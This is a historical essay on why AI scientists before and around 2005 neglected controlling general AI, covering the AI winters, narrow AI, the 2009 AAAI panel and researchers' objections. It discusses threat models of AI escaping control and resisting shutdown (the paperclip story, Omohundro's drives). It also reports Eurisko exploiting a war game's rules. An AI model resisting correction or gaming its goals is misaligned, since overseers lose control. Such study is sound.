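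The enthusiasm for AI that returned in the early 1980s was mostly for expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to one kind of problem. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But these programs had no common sense for handling questions their rules didn't cover. According to a story Nilsson repeats, McCarthy entered a male patient into the medical program MYCIN as having undergone amniocentesis, a test for pregnant women, and the program accepted it.

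Older researchers feared that the boom would end badly. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned colleagues that expectations were too high and urged them to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. In the winter that followed, DARPA's budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme fell from 47 million dollars to 31 million between 1987 and 1989. AI companies closed, and membership of the field's American association declined until 1996, when it levelled off at between 4,000 and 5,000. Nilsson blames sponsors for their inflated hopes and researchers for encouraging those hopes.

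Even then, DARPA increased its funding to Carnegie Mellon University for speech understanding and self-driving vehicles. Anyone could check whether a program had recognised a sentence or a vehicle had stayed on the road. The second winter also followed promises about commercial products rather than general intelligence. Someone who had lived through both winters had reason to distrust any large promise, including the largest one, general intelligence.

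### Settling for separate problems

Nilsson writes that researchers lowered their aims during the second AI winter. They concentrated on helping people instead of replacing them, and became content to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, word processors and other software. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a major shift from programs with general problem-solving abilities to specialised ones, and predicted that researchers would soon return to general ones.

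In the abstract of his lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to redefine AI. Some of their definitions left humans to do parts of the task that a human-level program should do. He thought this harmed students most, because they might mistake the smaller goal for the whole subject. Nilsson also blamed worry about "respectability". In a passage that Bostrom quoted in 2014 and Santilli reproduces online, he wrote that this worry had a stultifying effect on some researchers, who did not want to risk the standing they had won through solid progress.

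Researchers also had better reasons to work on separate problems. They could measure their progress on such a problem with a benchmark, a fixed test with a score that lets rival groups compare their methods. General intelligence had no equivalent. The best-known test for it was Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and a team could hardly use that to show a funder partial progress. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, judged such tests by whether they help researchers make progress.

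In 1997, thirty years after the date Simon had given, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The founders had expected a machine that could do this to reveal the principles of human thought, but Deep Blue did not. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) use it as their classic example of narrow AI, because it would have needed substantial reprogramming to do anything else. They write that after many valiant efforts the field "largely settled" for such systems.

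By 2005, an AI researcher was likely to be working with statistics. The approaches that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM. Researchers using those approaches wrote rules and facts for programs to reason with. In the newer approach, a program used many examples to estimate which answer was most probable. By 2006, a team with no Arabic speakers had used this method to translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy. The field's founders had expected that researchers would first need to learn how a human translator thinks, but the new method didn't require this. The newer approach also succeeded in October 2005, when a Volkswagen from Stanford drove itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert to win a race.

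Many people who did such work preferred to call it machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems rather than AI. These names were more exact and avoided a term that reminded funders of broken promises. Companies and government agencies had encouraged this by looking to computer technologies in general, rather than AI in particular, for help with their problems. A new name did not always mean a smaller ambition. In 2003, the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum called "computational intelligence" the manifest destiny of computer science. But the field was still fragmented. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) found no widely adopted vision of what AI was, so researchers with one view of the subject did not count progress under another as success.

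### The anniversary issue of 2005

Nilsson, a former president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in the winter 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*, which marked the association's twenty-fifth anniversary. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to get there by building one educable system with modest built-in abilities, rather than a special-purpose program for each task. People could then teach the system to do any of thousands of jobs.

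He also proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs, from unskilled labour to management, that machines could do acceptably. This answered the complaint that general intelligence could not be measured. The test would have been hard to run, but a system's score could rise gradually, which Turing's test did not allow.

Nilsson's title sounds like a colleague's reply to someone who brought up human-level AI at a conference, but it can also be read as a call to pursue the goal seriously. He probably intended both. Either way, he expected readers to find the idea faintly ridiculous, or at least unfamiliar as a research plan. Ten years earlier he had predicted a return to general programs, and he would hardly have needed to argue for one again if it had happened. But the association's own magazine printed the article, so a senior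 researcher could still defend the goal in public.

Some colleagues rejected the goal of human-level AI outright. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of a research institute in Florida, argued that human cognition "is not in short supply" and that AI need not imitate people any more than an aeroplane imitates a bird. Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would always want to model the brain. That was an argument about the long run, and Hayes and Ford better described what most of their colleagues were doing at the time. In 2004 McCarthy had also doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI, adding that "the researchers don't claim it."

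Mackworth was more content with the state of the field in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* (2005), published in the same anniversary issue. He wrote that researchers had given up "ideological purity" about methods and now focused on problems. He also agreed with critics who had chastised them for ignoring ethical concerns, including people's privacy, dignity and autonomy. Systems without general intelligence, such as databases and surveillance cameras, can threaten all three.

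Many researchers may have kept the ambition of building general intelligence while they earned their living from other work. The roboticist Brooks thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for the field's first sixty years. In *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk for the field's fiftieth anniversary, Nilsson compared AI researchers to mountaineers. Their climbing equipment had become so useful that many left for the green valleys, to work on problems in biology, business and defence. He thought that those who remained might need another fifty years or longer to reach the top.

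### The AI@50 poll

The anniversary conference, AI@50, was held at Dartmouth College in July 2006 and attended by five participants in the original workshop. *It's a no-brainer*, by the journalist Bradbury, reported the conference's verdict that developers still had far to go. Of the five, McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056, and Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then. Ray Solomonoff thought that really smart machines were not far off and that the danger was political, because people and governments could misuse such power.

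Participants also answered an informal poll of seven questions, including one on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), 41 per cent chose "More than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "Never". Taken at face value, these answers mean that about four in five respondents did not expect such machines within 50 years.

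The figures are too weak to show what AI scientists believed. Nobody now knows how many people attended or voted. DARPA had sponsored several dozen graduate students and young researchers to attend, and AI Impacts reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that many of the voters were probably students, not experts. The phrase "every aspect of human intelligence" may also have sounded as if it included consciousness, so someone who expected machines to do every human job but never to feel anything could reasonably have answered "Never". The result fits the other signs of pessimism from these years but adds little to them.

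### Why control was nobody's job

Only a few people were still trying to build general systems. Since 1984 Douglas Lenat had led Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter an enormous number of facts. Lenat predicted that Cyc would have human breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001, according to Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, a hostile survey of the field. Cyc's missed dates gave other researchers another reason to avoid such projects. In March 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, announced a company that would pursue human-level AI by imitating the brain.

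Most people in the field worked on one ability each. When a speech recogniser fails, it produces the wrong word, and it has no plans that could conflict with those of its makers. The paperclip story depends on a system that can plan in many areas and outwit its overseers. Speech and vision groups did not have to build such a system, so they did not encounter the problem in their own work. Even Oren Etzioni, who in 1994 had asked colleagues to make softbots safe, later led a project that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. When a program only collects facts from text, the question of which actions it must avoid does not arise.

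The move to narrow AI does not fully explain why researchers neglected the risk. The leading researchers of the 1960s wanted general intelligence, but hardly any of them worked on controlling it. Those who later defended the goal did little more. Nilsson's history of AI is more than 650 pages long, but only about four discuss the possible consequences of human-level AI. In those pages, he accepts that concerns about machines acquiring resources and protecting themselves are valid.

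Narrow research removed the most likely reason for AI scientists to study the risks of general AI in their ordinary work. Engineers usually study a machine's safety because they are building it or someone else soon will. An AI scientist in 2005 who thought the danger too remote to study would have seen nothing in the laboratory to contradict that view. The few groups that wanted to build general systems had little money or influence, and no funder or head of department was asking who would keep such a system under control.

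## The reasons AI scientists gave, and the panel of 2009

Hardly anyone asked AI scientists in 2005 why they weren't working on how to control general AI, so few of them explained it. Most of the explanations we have date from 2009 to 2015, and by the end of that period they were usually responses to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on how a general AI might escape control. They are still fair evidence of what people in the field had thought ten years earlier, because several of the scientists who gave them were already prominent then and the reasons were not new. McCarthy had given Michie two of the main ones in 1972.

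### Too far away to matter

Edward Feigenbaum, the expert-systems pioneer, told Khatchadourian in 2015 that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because "A.I. is eons away". Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't arrive within a million years. He thought much of the disagreement arose because people had different time scales in mind.

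At a symposium that December, Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that Ng and Yann LeCun, the director of Facebook's AI research, both raised the likelihood of another AI winter.

In 2005, it was reasonable to guess that general AI was far away, because the field's most famous forecasts had failed and no program had the common sense of a small child. But the evidence did not justify much confidence in that guess. Someone could think general AI most likely to arrive around 2100 and still see a one-in-ten chance of it arriving within thirty years. David McAllester, an AI researcher at the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per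 cent certain of fifty safe years, because it felt like hubris. The 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes McAllester repeating McCarthy's estimate of five to five hundred years. McCarthy had used that range to argue that policy could wait, but McAllester thought it prudent to start considering friendly AI because nobody could narrow the range down.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, answered by warning AI researchers that the missing breakthroughs could come overnight, as one had in nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered that atoms hold vast stores of energy, said that anyone who hoped to get power from them was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. About a decade later, other physicists used the idea to build the atomic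 bomb.

The story of Rutherford and Szilard is only one case, and Russell picked it because the expert was wrong. Many people who dismissed a technology were right, and AI's history up to 2005 contained far more premature promises than premature dismissals. The story does show why an expert's failure to see a short route is weak evidence that none exists, since Rutherford could not have seen one before Szilard took his walk. It also shows that a breakthrough may leave some time for preparation, since the bomb took years of engineering after the idea.

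Bostrom's reply applied even if AI was far off. He worried that the control problem, making a superintelligent machine do what people want, would take longer to solve than building AI. In the fable that opens *Superintelligence*, sparrows decide to raise an owl as their protector. Finding an owl egg looks so hard that they put off studying how to tame owls until they have one. If finding the egg takes thirty years and learning to tame an owl takes forty, the sparrows should start learning ten years before they start searching.

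Even if general AI was far off, waiting made sense only if people could work out how to control it quickly, and some AI scientists thought they could. In 2001 Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he was not concerned about whether AI would be friendly. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was such an enormous challenge that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Herbert Simon had said that people must keep a computer's goals in tune with their own, but that he was not convinced this would be difficult. Neither statement came with an argument, and in 2005 nobody had done enough work on control to know how long it would take.

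### Nothing to test and nothing to define

Etzioni told Khatchadourian, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." He accepted that the field would one day face profound philosophical questions. He had explored them decades earlier in a brief paper, probably the 1994 one with Weld, and had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively.

This is a serious objection in an experimental science, because nobody could test whether a safeguard would work on a general system before one existed. McAllester expected the first general systems to be safe because they would not be very intelligent, and he thought researchers could use them to test methods of keeping later ones friendly. If he was right, waiting for those first systems would do little harm.

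Bostrom doubted that researchers would have enough time to learn from a general AI system before AI became too capable to correct. He imagined them working for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then, after incredible labour, a village idiot. The brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, he argued, so the step from one to the other might be trivial for an engineer. Progress could look slow and harmless until it was one step away from radical superintelligence. McAllester and Bostrom therefore disagreed about how much time researchers would have, and there was no way to measure it in 2005.

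Russell turned Etzioni's demand around. Bostrom and others had listed problems that would arise if people achieved superintelligence, and as far as Russell knew, nobody had proved that those problems were not real. Which side should have to prove its case depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The field can reasonably wait for evidence of harm if the worst outcome is a faulty speech recogniser, but evidence of extinction would arrive too late to use.

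Other critics said that the central ideas had no clear meaning. LeCun said he did not want to talk about human-level intelligence because he didn't know what that meant. The phrase "intelligence explosion" was even less clear. Khatchadourian lists the questions that Good's account left open: whether intelligence could keep rising, where it would stop, whether better software design would be enough without slowly learning from experience, and whether a program could rewrite itself at all without breaking down. No programmer had yet written code that could substantially improve itself.

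These were reasonable questions, and Good's papers barely addressed them. But vague ideas can also prompt theoretical work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on neural networks in Switzerland, devised a theoretical program called a Gödel machine, which changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is good by the standard of its original goal. In theory, at least, this answers the worry about breakdown. Schmidhuber thought it would also give designers one chance, at the start, to set the machine on the right path, though other people could build machines with other goals. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which simulated minds run ever faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent.

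The lack of a definition was a good reason to distrust any forecast of an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker reason to ignore the problem of control. People can lose control of a machine without an intelligence explosion, as in Wiener's example of a war-game machine that was no more intelligent than its operators.

### Machines that do only what people build them to do

LeCun gave another reason at the 2015 symposium. He said machines would lack the basic instincts that drive people to do bad things to each other, and he could think of no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard pointed out that people who dislike or don't understand a machine's results can reprogram it.

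Samuel had said something similar in 1960. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away should become more worried as machines improve, but one who believes machines can't have harmful aims has no such reason to reconsider. LeCun's view implied that nobody would ever need to work on the problem. If he was wrong, Samuel had been wrong too, and the field could have discovered this long before 2005.

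The usual reply is the paperclip story, in which the system resists being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Steve Omohundro, a former professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, argued in his paper *Basic AI Drives* that all advanced systems are likely to develop such tendencies.

There was also some evidence from a real program, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote before he began Cyc. In 1981 it taught itself to play a naval war game. After ten thousand matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships and a strategy of sacrificing most of them. It decisively beat its human opponents in a national tournament, and they insisted on new rules. The next year Eurisko won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

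Eurisko had no wish to survive and could not have harmed anyone, but its fleets show that a program can pursue exactly the goal it was given and still do things that would appal the people who gave it that goal. LeCun's remark about instincts does not cover this case, because no instinct was involved. Doshi-Velez's remark does, since people could and did change the rules, and it was correct for every system that existed in 2005 or 2015. The dispute was over whether it would stay correct for a system that could foresee people's attempts to correct it and work against them.

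At a meeting of the Royal Society in London in 2015, a member of the audience told Bostrom that people can't even control basic computer worms, so they could not expect to contain a highly adaptive AI and would have to work with it or for it. Bostrom answered that he was a little frustrated, because some people thought control was hopeless and others thought it so easy that the problem would solve itself, and both views implied that there was no point in making an effort now.

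### Alarm, religion and nearer harms

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and technology commentator, thought the two sides were not having an honest conversation. He told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the fear of AI was "really about religion". He said people were turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition, and that one does not want to criticise other people's religions. Etzioni called the fear a "Frankenstein complex".

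The comparison with religion was fair to some believers, such as the Extropians, who had hoped to defeat death. But people's motives for making an argument do not determine whether it is correct, and Wiener had reached his conclusions by watching a draughts program. The comparison better explains why a scientist might not want to be associated with believers, since the association could harm the scientist's reputation.

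Several scientists worried that alarm about AI would itself do harm. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, asked in a memo how anxiety about losing control of machines, which some considered premature or mistaken, might slow or even stop research that would help people. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that prototypes in health care and transport had already shown their value, and that patients were dying because hospitals had not yet adopted them. He expected the harm from such delays to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had voiced about AI.

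The cost was real, and the fear of a shutdown had some basis, since Joy had asked people in 2000 to give up whole areas of research. Most of those who wanted work on controlling AI did not ask for this. According to Slate Star Codex, the leaders of the movement against AI risk agreed with both points repeated in articles about the sceptics: that human-level AI was nowhere near and that bans on AI research were idiotic.

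Biologists had faced this trade-off before. In 1974 and 1975 they halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material that combines sequences from different organisms, and met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines. The research then resumed. Paul Berg, who organised that meeting, suggested in 2009 that keeping quiet about a danger could also harm the field. He told a reporter that scientists should engage the public before the sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

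The last common reason was that nearer harms deserved the effort. Ng said in 2015 that unemployment was the biggest challenge. He was glad that other parts of society were studying the ethics of AI, but did not want to spend his own time on it. This was sensible for any one researcher, but it does not explain why almost everyone made the same choice. The field's American association had several thousand members in the 1990s, and a few dozen of them could have worked on how to control AI without noticeably slowing other research. Ng's division of labour also requires somebody to do the work he left to others, and in 2005 the only people doing it were a handful with no standing in the field.

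Bostrom feared in 2015 that concern about privacy, jobs and driverless cars would displace concern about the longer term. He added that it might be useful to connect the two, so that people saw them as parts of one continuum. Weld and Etzioni's work on softbots had made such a connection in 1994.

### The presidential panel

Horvitz, who was elected president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2007, began the first official attempt to judge these arguments in 2008, when he commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He had known I. J. Good and remembered him as a funny, creative man who called many of his own notions "partly baked". He found it odd that people outside the field were now studying Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines like a Bible. But he thought that even if the scenarios were crazy or unlikely, researchers could ask whether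 they might do something in advance about a poor outcome for humanity.

He also wanted the field to answer its critics. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI scientists would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He also said that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture, the comparison Rees had already made. The panel's charge reflected both motives. Members were to review the concern that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences, propose things the field could do early, and address what AAAI called the "myths and potential realities" of anxiety about the future.

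Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. Nearly all of its 25 members were well-known AI researchers, including Etzioni, Ng, McAllester, Mackworth and Sebastian Thrun. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden was one of the few from a neighbouring field. No members came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, so the people who had written most about the danger in the previous five years took no part in assessing it.

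The members split into three subgroups. McAllester led one on the pace of progress, concerns about control, and guidelines. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led another on disruptive advances that might come sooner, and David Waltz of Columbia University led a third on ethics and law. The members talked by email and telephone from mid-2008 and met in person at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

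Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its association with the biologists who met there in 1975, but they qualified the comparison in their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They wrote that the biologists had faced a rapid series of discoveries and had met soon after a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought that any urgency came from outsiders, and Horvitz and Selman gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as examples.

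### What the panel concluded

Six of the members joined the two chairs to present the discussions to other AI scientists at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, in a session scheduled for one hour, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Campbell (2009) reported in *Smart machines*, a *New Scientist* article, that the panel unanimously thought human-level AI possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most members doubted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines would begin in the foreseeable future, because no project then under way could lead to systems able to improve themselves. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," said Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. Criminals, for instance, might write software that ran on a person's phone, learned from the messages and bank details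 on it, and impersonated the owner.

The range of predicted dates for general AI deserved more attention than it got. At least one leading AI researcher estimated that it was about 20 years away, which meant 2029. Experts' estimates differed by a factor of fifty, so the field did not know when general AI would arrive. The panel could as easily have taken that uncertainty as a reason to start work on the risks early.

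In their interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They introduced these as worries of lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists. That was a strange description, since Turing, Wiener and Good had raised the concern and many computer scientists had shared it in Michie's poll.

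The sceptics on the panel still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Verifying a program means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within stated limits in every situation it can meet, including ones its designers never tried. Such research was close to what Wiener had asked for and to the work on self-examining programs that Green's group had suggested at Villa Serbelloni. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the ways machine intelligence might accelerate. They thought technical work on these would help people judge how likely and how dangerous each kind of acceleration was.

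In the next paragraph of the report, the subgroup on control suggested that the field tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It said scientists should share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", teach outsiders about the promise of AI, and turn attention back to shorter-term problems. The proposal to announce a low likelihood was hard to reconcile with what some panellists had just said, that the idea needed a definition before anyone could properly estimate its likelihood.

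The other two subgroups gave more practical advice. Tambe's group recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also wanted defences against intelligent malware to be developed before anyone had seen an attack. Waltz's group considered who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and how people are affected by machines that display feelings they do not have. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said the meeting had changed his thinking. He went in believing that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and came out wanting to speak up, above all about the vast amounts of data that others were collecting on people's lives.

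Selman later described the mood about the longer term to Khatchadourian: "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." In his slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that nobody had felt any great urgency and that warnings from outside AI had seemed too alarmist.

The effort to reassure people began badly. The New York Times ran its story under a headline about scientists who feared that machines would outsmart man, and in it Horvitz suggested that researchers might have to do some of their work in a high-security laboratory. In another interview, he was asked whether an automated receptionist he was building could lead to something that takes over the world. He said that was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But when the interviewer asked if he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed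 feelings.

### The missing rationale

The New York Times reported that the panel's report was due later in 2009. The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with an abstract that still described the final report as not yet issued. AAAI's page on the panel has the interim report and the slides from Pasadena but lists no final report. By contrast, a later presidential panel, chaired by Francesca Rossi, published a report on 17 topics in March 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

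Horvitz and Selman's interim report also did not give the rationale for scientists' comfort. The closest things to one are their remark about slow progress and the point from Pasadena that no current project could lead to self-improving machines. Both concern the state of AI in 2009, so they are reasons to think the danger was not close, but they don't bear on whether people could keep control of a general system once they had one.

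A reader of the interim report later wrote to McAllester, as chair of the subgroup on control, to ask what progress anyone had made in sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported that wording, but that he was unwilling to rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades and was trying his "very hardest to make it happen."

McAllester had said much the same to Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who wrote about their conversation in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* at the end of July 2009. By Fortnow's account, McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Then a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. He thought this could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely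 happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways computers never can.

McAllester, who led the panel's work on control, was not reassured himself, though his subgroup wanted to reassure others. Unlike Bostrom, he was eager to bring the chain reaction about, but he agreed with the outsiders that it might come within decades. By autumn 2024 he was teaching the subject to students. *AI Safety* (McAllester, 2024), a set of lecture slides for a deep learning course, begins with a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

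The 2012 reprint included a sharp comment by Itamar Arel, one of the researchers who still wanted to build general AI. He thought the interim report reflected the field's disappointment, because AI scientists had waited so long for a breakthrough that they could imagine only the narrow systems they had. He wanted them to assume for the sake of argument that human-level machines were plausible, and to ask how long people would be able to control them. He warned that simply dismissing the scenarios might prove to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's comment was gentler. He agreed with the panel that software that helps people work together is valuable, and thought nobody needed to plead for it alone, because more and more people would join the work over time, mostly for happy reasons.

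### The hundred-year study

Horvitz thought the panel had raised more questions than one meeting could settle. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year study to colleagues at Stanford, and the university accepted that June. A standing committee would recruit a new group of experts every five years or so to report on the state of AI and its effects on people's lives.

His framing memo lists 18 topics, from privacy to the philosophy of mind, including the loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether a superintelligence that threatened humanity was possible, how it might arise, and what research would help. The memo's tone is more open than the interim report's, though he still aimed to calm people. He wrote that anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might provide one by showing that the feared outcomes could not happen or how to make them less likely.

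By then the panel's leaders and successors were describing its conclusions more cautiously. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who had been on the panel, now chaired the standing committee of the new One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In 2015 she told a conference, in slides titled with the study's name, that the panel had found differences of opinion within AI about loss of control. Her summary fits McAllester's dissent better than "overall skepticism" does. Her slides also give deep learning as an example of a technical surprise that might bring a jump in capabilities, which the interim report had not mentioned.

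The study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired its panel of 17. He, Etzioni and Sarit Kraus had also been on the 2009 panel. The new panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

That finding is narrower than it seems. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the committee had asked about possible advances over 15 years and their influence on daily life in North American cities. The panel looked at eight areas, including transport, health care and entertainment. It concentrated on specialised systems instead of general intelligence, which it considered much further off, and deliberately gave little weight to views it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. Someone who feared a superintelligence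 in 2050 could accept the panel's conclusion, since the panel had not examined that fear and had no grounds to confirm or dismiss it.

The panel relied on a view of the technology that soon went out of date. It wrote that AI systems are specialised and that each application needs years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction". Two years later Grosz and Stone still said that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". They explained that a system that can help drive a car can't necessarily fold laundry, because the two jobs need very different algorithms. Within five years of that article, people were using a single language model to write programs, translate letters and explain their homework. Stanford HAI's *Mike Wooldridge*, an announcement of a talk by the chair of the study's third panel, gives October 2026 as the date of the next report. That report will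 cover how AI moved out of research laboratories and into schools, workplaces and public life, according to the project's website, AI100's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

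## Reputation, careers and places to publish

An AI scientist in 2005 could have found the argument for existential risk plausible and still have avoided the subject. Etzioni, LeCun and others gave reasons that concerned the danger itself, but scientists also had to consider how the subject would affect their reputations and whether anyone would fund or publish the work. They seldom discussed these concerns in public, so most of the evidence comes from people who wanted the field to take up the subject and were trying to work out why it hadn't.

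In June 2020, Andrew Critch at Berkeley and David Krueger at the University of Montreal knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), they suggested four historical reasons. First, so many people, including those not yet born, have a stake in human survival that a single researcher can hardly pursue it alone. Second, computer scientists had no culture of evaluating, in their publications, the harm that new technologies might do. Third, researchers tended to present relevant work as useful for smaller, more concrete safety problems. Fourth, the idea of existential risk from AI first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press reports deterred some academics.

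The number of people with a stake in the problem probably explains little of the neglect, since climate change also affects everyone alive and everyone to come, and many scientists study it. Researchers often explained their work in terms of smaller problems, which suggests that the neglect was slightly less complete than it looked. Someone who worked on verifying software might have helped reduce the risk without ever mentioning extinction. Science fiction and the publishing habits of computer scientists are more likely explanations, because both could deter a scientist from working on the risk even if they had no answer to the argument for it.

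### The company the idea kept

"Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told Khatchadourian in 2015, citing popular media, science fiction and the retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and writes a popular book instead. He thought that much of the shortage of serious work came from academics' fear of being confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Bostrom is not a neutral witness, since this explanation is more favorable to his subject than the possibility that academics had looked at it and found nothing there, but he had spent nearly twenty years trying to interest them in it.

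Bostrom had also given people some grounds for suspicion. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a biographical chapter about him, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He introduced the term "existential risk" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which came out of the same movement, so a computer scientist who looked up the source in 2005 would have found a transhumanist journal. By 2015 he wore an ankle band with contact details for Alcor, an Arizona company that stores its clients' bodies in liquid nitrogen in the hope that they can one day be revived. These associations gave cautious readers an easy reason to stop before they reached the paperclip argument, although they don't affect the argument itself.

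Even sympathisers noticed the resemblance to religion. In 2005 Zack Davis, then seventeen and later a member of the community of readers around Yudkowsky, wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, except more plausible. Twenty years later, in a letter to a journalist, Davis called the comparison the educated layman's default reaction, and a mistake. He argued that if an intelligence explosion is a real future event, people need concepts that describe it, and old religious hopes and fears are unlikely to provide them. He granted that talk of immortality and superintelligence has little credibility at first, even if both turn out to be possible.

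Even Rees, a distinguished astronomer who was willing to alarm the public about technology, kept his distance from the singularity and put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". An untenured computer scientist had strong reason to do the same.

### Degrees, supervisors and grants

The people who wrote most about the danger could not give it much authority. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and it went badly because Horgan assumed he was a disciple of Kurzweil. To outsiders, Kurzweil the optimist and Yudkowsky, who warned of extinction, looked like members of one movement. In a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan noted that Yudkowsky had never attended college and found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writings, though he counted it as part of their charm. Horgan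 had also described the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from war, inequality and climate change.

A missing degree matters to anyone who has to build a career on the subject, even though it does not make an argument wrong. A doctoral student in computer science needs a supervisor who can judge the work, usually one with a grant to pay for it. The student then needs a conference that will accept the results and a hiring committee that will give credit for them. Someone who wanted to study the control of general AI in 2005 could rely on none of these. Unusual topics were easier to pursue in philosophy. Bostrom's doctoral dissertation used probability theory to estimate how long humanity might last. It baffled his advisers, but they respected him and mostly left him alone.

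AI conferences accepted some work on harm, such as Weld and Etzioni's 1994 softbot paper, but that paper presented a method that others could test. Nobody had such a method for a system more capable than its makers, and a student who looked for one might have spent years without anything to publish.

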